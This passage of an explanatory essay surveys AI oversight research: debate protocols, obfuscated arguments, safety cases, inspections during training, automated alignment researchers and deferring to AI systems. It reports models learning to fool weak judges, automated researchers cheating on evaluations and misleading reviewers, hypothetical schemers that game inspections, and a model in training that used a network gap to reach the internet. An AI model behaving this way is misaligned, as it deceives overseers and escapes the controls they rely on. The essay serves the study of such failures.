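Each claim has a probability of one half, and both claims in any pair are true a quarter of the time, but all three can never be true. If C is instead "the roll is 1 or 4", every claim and every pair keeps the same probability, but all three are true a quarter of the time. An overseer who knew only the probabilities of single claims and pairs couldn't tell an impossible z from a fairly likely one.

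Rohin Shah thought an ordinary debate might settle P_H(z). Two debaters who disagreed about the total could keep splitting z in half until they disagreed about one sentence. Irving saw no way for a person to judge that sentence, because its probability would still depend on everything else in z. Shah also worried that a sufficiently intelligent agent would find the cases where the small groups are misleading. Irving didn't think this was inevitable. Engineers can prove limits on the rounding errors in some computer calculations, and no agent, however intelligent, can find an input that breaks a proven limit. But somebody would have to establish similar limits for judgements about z, and Irving wasn't sure the method would work.

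He did think that a working version would catch contradictions that a single debate can miss. He borrowed an example from economist Tyler Cowen, in which government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it doesn't. An agent could recommend the stimulus to one legislative committee and the higher wage to another, and each committee would hear a consistent argument. The contradiction should lower a score given to z as a whole.

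### Rare exceptions

Even with a perfect z, a network answers most of the questions. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Christiano's post, imagined training the network on N human answers and then using it to answer 10N more questions from the same pool. The network can't distinguish training questions from the others, but it could give catastrophic answers at random, with a 1 in 10N chance on each question. It would then have about a 90% chance of giving none during training and about a 63% chance of giving at least one in use.

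Christiano agreed that training on a random sample guarantees good behaviour only on average, and that developers would need other methods for rare failures. His rule has the narrower purpose of helping the overseer tell whether an answer is good or bad. If the overseer cannot tell, no amount of testing for rare failures would help. Shah made the related point that a network rewarded for answering as people would might do so only as a means to some other goal. The random sample is also an idealisation, because a network that can work out the date may be able to tell training from use.

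### Has anyone tried it?

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested the whole method. In 2021, Barnes said on Filan's podcast that she and her colleagues didn't have "anything in mind here that actually seems like it would work", although she thought the direction was right. One practical obstacle is searching for z, because gradient descent works on a network's parameters but not on a long text. Christiano listed this among his worries, since the method can't compete if finding z is much harder than training a network on D directly.

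*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) describes a system with versions of both terms in Christiano's rule. Its hypotheses are sentences in ordinary language. It fits the prior over these sentences to people's judgements and translates each sentence into a computer program to measure how well it matches the data. However, the system is designed to learn from a few examples, not to condense billions of them.

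*Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* comes closer to the search for z. One language model repeatedly rewrites the instructions given to another, keeping those that earn the most reward. The researchers deliberately used rewards that a model could exploit. The winning instructions described the exploits in plain language, and deleting those passages improved the model's behaviour while preserving its legitimate gains. This is encouraging because people could read the strategy that the search found. But the search selected on reward alone, with no human prior, and instructions for an already capable model contain far less than everything a network knows.

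Background text can also change how a model generalises. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on artificial documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, then gave them identical further training. The models could end up with different values depending on the specification. The researchers supplied the specifications, whereas Christiano's method would have to find z by search.

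Developers who tried the full method would probably want a language model to replace most of the people in the first two steps, because a search could require millions of judgements. But Bazigaran and Sohn found, in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, that people and language models generalise differently. In their game, the player sees one or more numbers and has to infer the concept behind them. People switched flexibly between mathematical rules and similarity, and could generalise from a single number. The models relied more on mathematical rules and needed more examples. If a model like these judged plausibility without first learning from people's judgements, the search would use a different prior from the one the analyst had approved.

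## Can debate supply the reasons for a strategy?

With imitative generalisation, the overseer approves a rule for choosing background knowledge but may need trustworthy helpers to apply it. Debate requires less approval in advance, because before training the judge approves only the rules of a contest, such as how long the agents may speak and what evidence they may show. When an agent later recommends building the northern section of the railway first, an advocate and a critic of equal skill argue over the recommendation. They narrow their disagreement to one small step, and the judge rules on that step.

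In debate, the critic is usually a copy of the advocate, so it improves whenever the advocate does. The agent that finds strategy X also learns to attack it, and both sides have to argue in terms the analyst can check. In the toy model of depth, the analyst had to wait a round for an agent that could help them understand X.

A debate follows only one path through a much larger tree of arguments, and Barnes told Filan that a win is evidence only if the losing side played reasonably well. An analyst who endorses the northern section after a debate is therefore relying on the critic's failure to find a flaw, and may understand little of the case for that section.

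### Counting primes in twenty splits

Irving and colleagues show how two debaters could settle the number of primes below a large limit. Suppose the limit is one million. The correct answer is 78,498, but Alice says 78,499.

1. Alice must also say how many primes are below 500,000. She gives the correct figure, 41,538, which commits her to 36,961 in the upper half.
2. Bob says that the mistake is in the upper half.
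3. Alice splits the upper half at 750,000 and gives a figure for each part. Bob again picks the part with the mistake.
4. After about 20 splits, only one number is left, say 999,999, and Alice has to claim that it is prime. The judge divides it by 3, and Bob wins.

The judge has done some addition and checked one number. If Alice had told the truth throughout, Bob would have had no mistake to point to.

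The general result concerns PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. ("Moderate" means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.) Irving and colleagues prove that for every yes-or-no problem in PSPACE there is a fast judge with whom optimal play leads to the right answer. A judge who sees only an answer and a supporting proof can handle the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. In a debate, Alice can win if

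- ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Here q is the question, x₀ is Alice's first statement, x₁ is Bob's reply, and H is the judge's verdict. In words, Alice can make an opening statement that leaves her an answer to any reply from Bob, and so on until the judge says yes.

The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge is an algorithm that never misapplies its rules. Bob has to know which half contains the mistake, and finding out can be as hard as counting the primes himself. Counting the primes up to 2²⁰⁰ would take roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps with the fastest method Irving and colleagues cite. The theorem therefore describes what perfect players would do, and leaves open whether training can produce players who come close. Irving and colleagues call these results only analogies.

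A proof in *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) also assumes all-powerful debaters, and shows that they would need very little of the judge's time. Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's result for that operation, and the two inputs to it. For a computation with s operations, that is log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million operations.

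### Arguments that go round in circles

A dishonest debater might try to avoid ever reaching a step that the judge can check. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on experiments in which people debated physics problems before judges who knew little physics. A randomly chosen debater picked the next claim to discuss, so a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question, and the debate might go on indefinitely.

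Barnes and Christiano's remedy was to deduct a small part of a debater's score, say 0.05, each time the debater chooses to go a level deeper into the argument. Suppose Alice says that the railway can repay its bonds because its income will cover the payments, and that its income will cover the payments because it can repay its bonds. Bob gives a different answer and declines to go deeper. If Alice declines too, the judge trusts neither answer. If she goes deeper, she loses 0.1 each time she goes round the two-level loop and never reaches a claim the judge can check. A debater with a sound argument reaches such a claim after a few levels and wins.

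Before they learned of these payments, researchers had disagreed about whether debate resists circular arguments better than amplification or *market making*. In market making, which Hubinger proposed, one model predicts what a person will eventually conclude, and a second model looks for arguments that would change the prediction. A person who consults the first model may get answers that support each other in a circle.

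Debate's defenders said the judge sees the whole path, so an opponent can point out any short loop. In amplification, each copy sees only its own question. A loop longer than the transcript could still go unnoticed, but the defenders hoped the honest debater could say early on that there wasn't enough time to settle the question.

A sceptic objected that circular arguments break the link between debate and HCH. Anyone who trusted HCH could trust debate if the debaters' arguments followed HCH's tree of subquestions, but clever debaters might use arguments that don't fit any such tree. The reply was that HCH has the same weakness, since its copies can also pass a question round in a loop. The sceptic found the payments promising. Amplification and market making have other attractions. Amplification has a known limit in HCH, and market making can reward its agents one step at a time, as MONA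 does.

Payments work against circular arguments because those arguments never reach a step that can be checked. Payments don't help when an argument ends in small, checkable steps but nobody knows which step is wrong.

### One flaw in a hundred steps

Suppose Alice argues that building the northern section first will save money. Her argument has 100 steps, all of which must hold, and one is wrong. Bob knows from thousands of old budgets that her conclusion is false, but neither he nor Alice can tell which step is wrong. If Bob picks a step at random, he finds the flaw 1% of the time. In the other 99% of debates, the judge sees that the step he picked holds and rewards Alice.

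Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument*. As far as they could tell, a debater could construct one for every physics question they were studying. In their recipe, a debater defending a false claim F picks another claim A that is about 50% likely to be true, then asserts both A and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false: the implication if A is true, and A otherwise. The debater then splits each assertion in the same way, which gives four assertions with one false, then eight, and so on. After seven rounds there are 128, each with a 1 in 128 chance of being the false one.

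Both debaters can be certain that a flaw exists and still be unable to find it. A quick test shows that RSA-2048, a very large number used as a challenge in cryptography, is not prime. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of those claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably say which could also factor RSA-2048.

A judge can't simply reject long arguments, because honest ones can be long and fragile too. Suppose Alice's conclusion is true and all 100 steps of her argument hold. A dishonest Bob can say that each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, which would leave only a 37% chance that they all hold. The judge checks one step and finds it sound, but would almost always find the same if Alice were lying. Barnes and Christiano found that judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single step to favour the honest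 side, and thought this was probably unreasonable to ask.

One reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument was of this suspicious kind. The reply was that an expert may be suspicious because they have solved many physics problems and sense that an approach will get messy, and that this suspicion is hard to justify to a judge who hasn't solved any.

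This is the endorsement problem again. The analyst has 100 simple reasons for the northern section but can't tell whether together they support it. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident of far more answers than they could defend step by step to a layperson. Likewise, an agent's reason may be short in its own terms but enormously long in the analyst's. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the version a person can judge may be too long for the AI system to write out, even when the version an AI system can judge is short.

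Barnes and Christiano argue that when debaters have limited computing power, we can trust only conclusions in MA, a much weaker class than PSPACE. MA covers problems with a proof of moderate length that a checker can verify quickly with the help of random choices. Amplification has an equivalent problem, because an overseer can split a question into subquestions that the model doesn't know how to answer. Nobody can always distinguish such a tree of subquestions from a good one without going through all of it.

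### Writing out every step

One reply is to make the advocate write the whole argument down. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, design debates in which the honest side never needs unlimited computing power. Their simplest version for long tasks has three steps:

1. Alice carries out a procedure of T steps and records the result of each one.
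2. Bob goes through the record and points to any step that he thinks is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, asking a person if it depends on human judgement.

An honest debater needs computing time roughly proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not depend on T. Bob can find the flaw because he can check every step himself. This checking relies on the theory's assumption that both debaters can accurately predict what a person would say about any step.

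People don't always agree, so another version uses probabilities. At each step, Alice states the probability that a person would answer yes. A random number then decides which answer the debate continues with, and both debaters contribute to that number so that neither controls it. Bob can stop the debate at any step, and the judge then asks multiple people to answer that step.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of reviewing studies on caffeine and learning. Alice leaves one study out and says there is a three-quarters chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. Bob objects. Alice wins if about three-quarters of the people asked find a clear flaw, and otherwise Bob wins.

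Small errors at many steps can still add up, so the proof requires the procedure to be *K-Lipschitz*, which means that changing the probabilities of individual judgements by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by less than K × δ. If K is 2, errors of one percentage point in every judgement change the final probability by less than two points. If K is as large as T, one-point errors in a hundred judgements could reverse the answer.

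The number of human judgements depends on K² and not on T, but it can be very large. As written, the protocol samples the disputed step 192d² log 100 times, where d is 150K rounded up. Even with K = 1, that comes to about 20 million judgements. Researchers rarely try to keep such constants small in proofs of this kind, so a practical version might need far fewer judgements.

The main restriction of doubly-efficient debate is that someone must be able to write out an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. An advocate who learned about railways from thousands of old budgets may not have such an argument. The method avoids obfuscated arguments by excluding many of the cases that made the endorsement problem hard.

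### Betting on where the flaw is

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to short debates but no longer ask Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, splits a claim into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, only has to say how likely they are to be true. In outline, the debate runs as follows:

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives his own probability for it.
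2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability to every combination of answers to the subclaims. A random draw from these probabilities picks one combination, which implies an answer to the claim above.
4. The rules compare this answer with Bob's earlier probability, and Alice scores if she was right about the direction of his error.
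5. Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round.
6. In the last round, a person's judgement takes the place of the random draw.

In each round Alice's reward is

- weight × s × (outcome − p)

where p is Bob's probability for the claim, the outcome is 1 for true and 0 for false, and s is 1 if she called p too low, −1 if she called it too high, and 0 otherwise. Bob's reward is the negative of hers. The weight grows from round to round, so that an honest Alice who finally catches Bob in a lie gains more than she lost earlier.

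Suppose Alice presents the argument with one flaw in 100 steps, and Bob says each step has a 99% chance of holding. If Alice picks a step and says his estimate is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, for an average of zero. In the earlier kind of debate, she won 99% of the time because Bob couldn't locate the flaw. In this kind, she can't gain from his ignorance unless she knows more about the flaw than he does.

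But Bob could use the same tactic against an honest Alice by casting a little doubt on every step of a sound argument. The protocol therefore favours arguments that can survive a few errors. Let z be the correct answers to the subclaims, and let z′ be answers in which each one is wrong with probability at most ε. A way of splitting a claim is *ρ-stable* if, for every ε and every such z′,

- the probability that z′ gives a different answer to the main claim ≤ ρ × ε

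Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. Suppose 60 of 90 studies are favourable. Overturning 15 of the 60 would remove the majority. If we choose those 15 at random, each favourable study has only a 25% chance of being overturned, but the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 4. A chain of 100 steps that must all hold is much less stable. If we put one error in a random step, each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, but the chain always breaks, so ρ is 100.

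Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about a debate with d levels of splitting. First, if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, her expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. Second, for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob with only moderately more computing power who limits her average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. Developers could therefore tell from Alice's average reward whether training had worked.

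Stability affects only whether honest arguments succeed. If Alice can support a true claim only with unstable arguments, the protocol rejects the claim, as the cautious developer's policy would. The northern section might pass if its case rests on many independent old projects, most of which came in under budget. It would probably fail if its case rests on a delicate chain of claims about how contractors, lenders and councils respond to one another.

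Stability also determines how many debates training needs. If Bob challenges subclaims at random, training needs around q^d debates to catch a single flaw. The new protocol needs around ρ^d. With ten subclaims per round (q = 10), three rounds (d = 3) and ρ = 4, the new protocol needs about 64 debates instead of 1,000. When all the subclaims must hold, ρ equals q, so the new protocol needs about as many debates as random challenges do.

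The proofs have practical limits. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof constructs Bob with a procedure that needs the correct answers at every step, so developers couldn't run it and would have to hope that training finds him some other way. The guarantees also hold only on average, so Bob might still do badly on a few questions.

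According to one theorem, Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε once training settles. For the theorem to guarantee 95% accuracy when ρ is 4 and d is 3, each of its two main conditions can fail on only about 1 question in 25,600. An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, which three of its authors found and fixed by redefining stability.

### What a safety case would need

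A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, drafted one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. Their argument rests on four claims:

- Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
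- An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
- The agent will not become much less honest during deployment.
- The setting in which it works can tolerate some errors.

Prover-estimator debate mainly supports the second claim. Even perfect debate rules wouldn't help if training stopped while the agent was still far from playing well, or if the agent behaved honestly only until deployment. The fourth claim is easier to defend for a research agent whose colleagues can repeat an experiment than for a legislature that builds one railway. Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques".

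Honesty may not be enough either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that an agent can follow the rules and tell the truth and still disclose information it shouldn't. For instance, a debater might expose a contractor's confidential bid without making a false statement.

### Does debate help a weaker judge?

The first experiment, in 2018, used images of handwritten digits. Two agents took turns revealing pixels to a simple classifier, each trying to make it choose a different digit. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. But the agents could reveal only genuine pixels, and there is no equally simple way to guarantee that every claim about a railway is true.

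*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews later experiments with text, which had mixed results. In 2022, short debates about long passages didn't help judges. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues let advisers read a text that was hidden from the judge, and found that debate worked better than *consultancy*, in which one adviser argues for a single answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues got similar results with stronger language models in 2024. A 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton found that when debaters had no hidden text, debate didn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly.

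Consultancy resembles the ordinary case of asking a single AI system for advice. In these studies, the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that when language models judged claims about Covid and climate, consultancy could bring larger gains but carried greater risks, while debate was more robust, especially with a weaker judge.

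Carro and colleagues ran five experiments, with a total of 507 people and no hidden text, on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life. Participants first chose between a true and a false statement. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each of which had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again.

| Judge | Before | After |
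|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after a consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The improvement in the first row was statistically significant, but it left people only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing. A weighted vote among several judges did better, at 65.3%. People who answered a question about a related topic after a debate also seemed to improve, from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Worryingly, in groups of similar language-model judges, a minority with the right answer gave way to the majority more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected itself.

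None of these experiments with text trained the debaters to win, although such training is supposed to make the critic reliable. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested such training at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the debate version, the model played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who criticised it. The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. In the ordinary version, the judge saw only Alice's solution.

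Under ordinary training, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With debate, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the two. The researchers cared more that accuracy stayed near its peak, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training. When they weakened the judge further, the model learned to fool it sooner, but giving Alice a chance to reply to Bob made up for this.

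Kenton and colleagues summarise other recent results that are less encouraging. Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters on mathematics and saw accuracy rise, but their critic learned to win with spurious objections. Gould and colleagues (2026) found that adding a critic helped, but optimising it brought little further benefit. Elasky and colleagues (2026) found that debate without training helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

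Debate at Google DeepMind worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critic's arguments. In early runs, the criticisms from Bob, the critic, grew longer until he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) lists this bias among the known weaknesses of language models as judges, along with a preference for their own writing. Kenton and colleagues think that training by debate will probably lead to such tricks by default. The researchers limited Bob to between 50 and 150 words, which solved the problem but sometimes left him too little room to explain himself. A critic of the northern section might need far more than 150 words to explain its flaws.

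## Who approves the way the next model is trained?

A debate judge, like any overseer, can reward only what a model does during training. Suppose an analyst with excellent helpers rates every recommendation about the infrastructure bill correctly. Training could still produce either an agent that aims for good railways or one that aims to win business for a certain contractor and recommends good railways only to get through training. Both agents would earn the same ratings, so the analyst would see a difference only after the ratings stop.

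Hubinger separates two problems. *Outer alignment* is whether we would like a model that really pursued the goal that training rewards, and *inner alignment* is whether training produces such a model. Amplification and debate mainly improve the goal. For inner alignment, somebody has to examine the model as it forms and decide whether training should continue. That person is approving a training procedure before anyone knows which strategies it will find.

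### Inspections during training

Developers could wait until training ends to inspect the model, and start again if they found a fault. Hubinger thinks this could catch a model that has learned a rough substitute for the intended goal, but probably not one that is trying to trick the inspectors. He therefore wants to check for deception earlier, before it becomes established.

One of his proposals adds *intermittent oversight* to imitation training. The model M learns to imitate Amp(M), a person who answers questions with M's help. Developers hold this target fixed for a while, then update it with a newer version of M. At each update, a person assisted by a previous version checks the current one for deceptive or otherwise catastrophic behaviour, using tools for seeing inside the network and inputs designed to make it misbehave. For the infrastructure bill, the analyst and the existing helpers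 would check a new helper for faults before anyone consulted it about the railway.

These inspections have to be frequent, because a model that has become deceptive may start hiding the fact. If training doesn't naturally produce models that are interpretable with the tools, no model passes and the project stops.

*Relaxed adversarial training* goes further and makes the inspection part of the training signal. M trains to imitate Amp(M) and, at the same time, to lower the probability of catastrophe that Amp(M) assigns to it. In simplified form, training minimises

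- (M's imitation error) + λ × (the probability of catastrophe, according to Amp(M))

where λ sets the weight of the second term. Let λ be 1. A model with an imitation error of 0.10 and a 5% estimated chance of catastrophe scores 0.15. A slightly worse imitator, with an error of 0.12 and a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, scores 0.121, so training prefers it.

This pushes M towards being easy to inspect, but also towards anything else that lowers the estimate, including ways of fooling Amp(M). In an online exchange about such schemes, Hubinger considered making the inspection pass-or-fail instead, so that M would gain nothing by looking better than it had to. He decided against it because he expected transparency to be hard enough that training would need a strong push towards it. He also thought many models would have goals of their own that gave them a reason to game the inspection anyway.

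### Going back to before the fault

An attack on the overseer might also develop over many training steps, each of which looks harmless. In the same exchange, Hubinger said that an overseer who wants to understand a model needs to know how each part of it arose. He suggested inspecting a series of versions together.

Let M₁, M₂, M₃, … be successive versions of the model, and let r be the smallest number of steps in which training could introduce an attack. Amp(Mᵢ) inspects every version from Mᵢ₊₁ to Mᵢ₊ᵣ₋₁ for attacks in preparation. If r is 100, the analyst working with version 500 examines versions 501 to 599. If they find an attack taking shape at version 560, developers go back to version 559 and retrain from there in a way that avoids it. This applies the inductive argument to stretches of training instead of finished models.

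The other participant found it odd that a larger r, which ought to make the problem easier, gives the overseer more versions to inspect. Hubinger replied that the overseer could use binary search to find the last version it can still vouch for. With 1,000 versions, that takes about ten inspections. This works only if a fault stays visible once it has appeared. If version 560 has a visible fault that version 750 has learned to hide, an overseer that passes version 500 and checks version 750 next may pass that too and never look at version 560.

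When asked how the overseer would look for attacks and be sure of catching every kind, Hubinger said that this was the hard part and still a very open question. He hoped the overseer could approve only models that it could verify were being transparent, and treat any doubt as a reason to retrain, so that it wouldn't need a list of possible attacks.

The scheme also assumes that training is slow and continuous, so that some earlier version, once amplified, can always oversee the current one. Hubinger said he would be surprised if future methods weren't smooth in this way. His questioner was less sure, and imagined gradient descent with an added component that predicts where training is heading and jumps straight there. In the notation above, r would then be 1, leaving no intermediate versions to inspect.

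### Stronger than which model?

Hubinger says that intermittent oversight guarantees an overseer at least as strong as any target M has been trained to imitate. But M may be stronger than its targets. For example, it might compress what they do into a more efficient form, which he thinks it must do for the method to be practical. If the target's ability is 50, the overseer's is 60 and M's is 70, the guarantee holds but M is still stronger than the overseer. When a reader asked about the guarantee, Hubinger confirmed that it covers only the overseer and the target. Even an overseer stronger than M could miss a fault if faults are easier to hide than to find.

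He proposes verifying that the model is *myopic*, which is a simpler property than the absence of deception. A myopic model chooses each output by a fixed standard, such as how close it is to what HCH would say, rather than for its consequences. If the analyst asks who guarantees the railway's bonds, a myopic helper gives the answer HCH would give, while a non-myopic one might give a vaguer, simpler answer to make the analyst easier to predict next time.

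A myopic model would have no reason to weaken the next inspection, because the benefit would come only later. The overseer could then rule out the worst behaviour even if it were weaker than M in general, as long as it could recognise myopia in M. MONA's step-by-step training can't guarantee myopia in this sense, so Hubinger's answer depends on tools that can show how a network chooses its outputs.

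### When AI systems do the research

In these proposals, people design the training and AI systems help inspect the result. By August 2026, AI systems were designing some of the training too. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a study at Anthropic in which copies of Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to correct ten known faults in smaller models, including deception, flattery and giving in to disguised harmful requests.

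Four agents first surveyed the literature on a fault. Five automated researchers then worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading one another's results as they went. Each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. If a monitor approved the code, the researcher had about 30 minutes on one processor to train the small model, and a separate program scored it on three to five tests. For each test, the score was

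- closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, has closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each test. Closing 0.9 of the gap on one test and 0.4 on another gives 0.6, but closing none of it on any one test makes the overall score zero, so a method couldn't win by ignoring a test. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

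For all ten faults, the winning method improved the model on a further test that the automated researchers had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety also spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the automated figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

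In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had produced a set of about 2,400 examples that brought the early version to 65% on an automated alignment audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. An older model had designed part of its successor's training, and the examples were judged by their audit results, so nobody had to understand in advance why they would work. However, the audit covered only the ten faults, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains in any of their experiments would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

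Monitoring caught some of the automated researchers cheating, and flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 cases the researcher resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, in ten it copied the format of a test into its training data, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. A few cases involved more than one of these. None of the flagged methods was among those the team reported. The count includes only what the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues note that their researchers weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

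The design depends on having a test for each fault. According to Chen and colleagues, Bowkis and others have argued that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, where flawed human judgement lets their errors through. Developing better oversight methods is such a task, since no benchmark can show whether an analyst was right to endorse the northern section. Some faults might also appear only after days of work, in which case an automated researcher couldn't try hundreds of ideas in a weekend. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability.

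### Deciding when to defer

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* discusses the research that people can't check. Deferring means letting AI systems do virtually all the work of developing their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. If developers are in a rush, the post recommends deferring to systems only slightly more capable than the work requires. More capable systems are harder to oversee and more likely to be *schemers*, which fake good behaviour while pursuing their own aims. Waiting for a faster system would gain little, because one only as capable as top human experts might already work 30 times as fast as they do.

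The first such system needn't be perfect if it makes its successors better. Redwood Research calls the range of starting points from which this works the "Basin of Good Deference". As a made-up example, suppose each system has a quality q between 0 and 1, and its successor's quality is q + 0.5 × (q − 0.6). A system that starts at 0.70 has successors at 0.75 and then about 0.83, while one that starts at 0.50 has successors at 0.45 and then about 0.38. The threshold in this example is 0.6, but nobody knows where the real one lies. Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but not that it is easy to reach.

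Staying in the basin also takes work. If making the next model more capable takes ten weeks of research and keeping it trustworthy takes another three, the second task adds a 30% "tax". Redwood Research thinks the tax could be negligible or, at times, exceed 1,000%. A developer whose rivals are close behind may not have time for the extra work, though the AI systems might gain time by sharing safety methods or persuading governments to act. The post puts the chance of success above 90% given a good start and a lead of about a month.

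For a good start, Redwood Research mostly assumes that developers have dealt with scheming separately, that nobody has tampered with the training data, and that the model doesn't act differently because it recognises a test. Hubinger's inspections are supposed to find these problems. Without these problems, developers can test how a system behaves and keep improving it, but they still need evidence that good behaviour on work they can check will carry over to work they can't.

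In September 2026, OpenAI said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement by AI systems until it is safe, partly because people might lose the ability to supervise it (Business Today, *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*).

### Plans unlike any in training

In December 2022, Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture asked Christiano whether good judgement would carry over in this way. Christiano had described a planning AI that proposes plans and a supervising AI that helps people evaluate them. Alfour imagined supervisors who can judge plans that run for a day. The planner then learns to plan years ahead and proposes a plan whose harm comes much later, and the supervisors approve it. They can't have practised on such plans, because nobody can carry out catastrophic plans to produce training examples.

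Christiano pointed out that the planner hadn't carried out such plans either. Whatever let it plan years ahead, such as deduction or a forecasting method that works over any period, should also be available to the supervisor. In his simple version, the two are parts of one network and learn from the same data. One part is rewarded for good plans and the other for accurate answers about what plans will do. If the planner tries ten techniques online and the tenth works, the supervisor sees all ten results. Alfour suggested several ways a planner might improve, but Christiano didn't think any of them would leave the supervisor behind.

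This is a good reply to the claim that supervisors must fall behind on unfamiliar plans, but it gives less assurance that they will pass on what the network knows. Christiano argued that training could always make the supervisor report the planner's implicit beliefs, and would settle on something else only if the alternative scored better. But telling people what they find convincing might well score better. Christiano said his research focused on cases where the planner understands something that the supervisor doesn't use in its answers. He also accepted that a deceptive model might earn high rewards for its own purposes, which better evaluations wouldn't prevent.

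Alfour's other worry was that the planner would build a successor, or become part of a larger system, that nobody could align. Christiano called this "buck-passing". If the first system is hard to align only because it will build a second, somebody still has to explain why the second is hard to align. People would also judge the planner's decisions partly by their effect on later systems. Alfour replied that timing mattered, and he didn't know how developers could ensure that AI systems could do alignment work before they became dangerous. Redwood Research's advice to defer early, and to speed up the abilities that safety research needs, is one attempt at this.

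### Permission to continue a training run

Redwood Research thought that in an ideal world developers would have to present something like a safety case before making their systems more capable, but didn't expect this to happen. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) had proposed such arguments a few years earlier, for decisions about training as well as deployment. One kind of argument it discusses is that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, which is hard to claim for a model that doesn't exist yet.

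Events in 2026 made OpenAI more interested in this question. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that a model trained for long tasks had failed during internal use in ways the company's evaluations had missed. On 20 September, a model in training used a gap in network settings to get limited internet access. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

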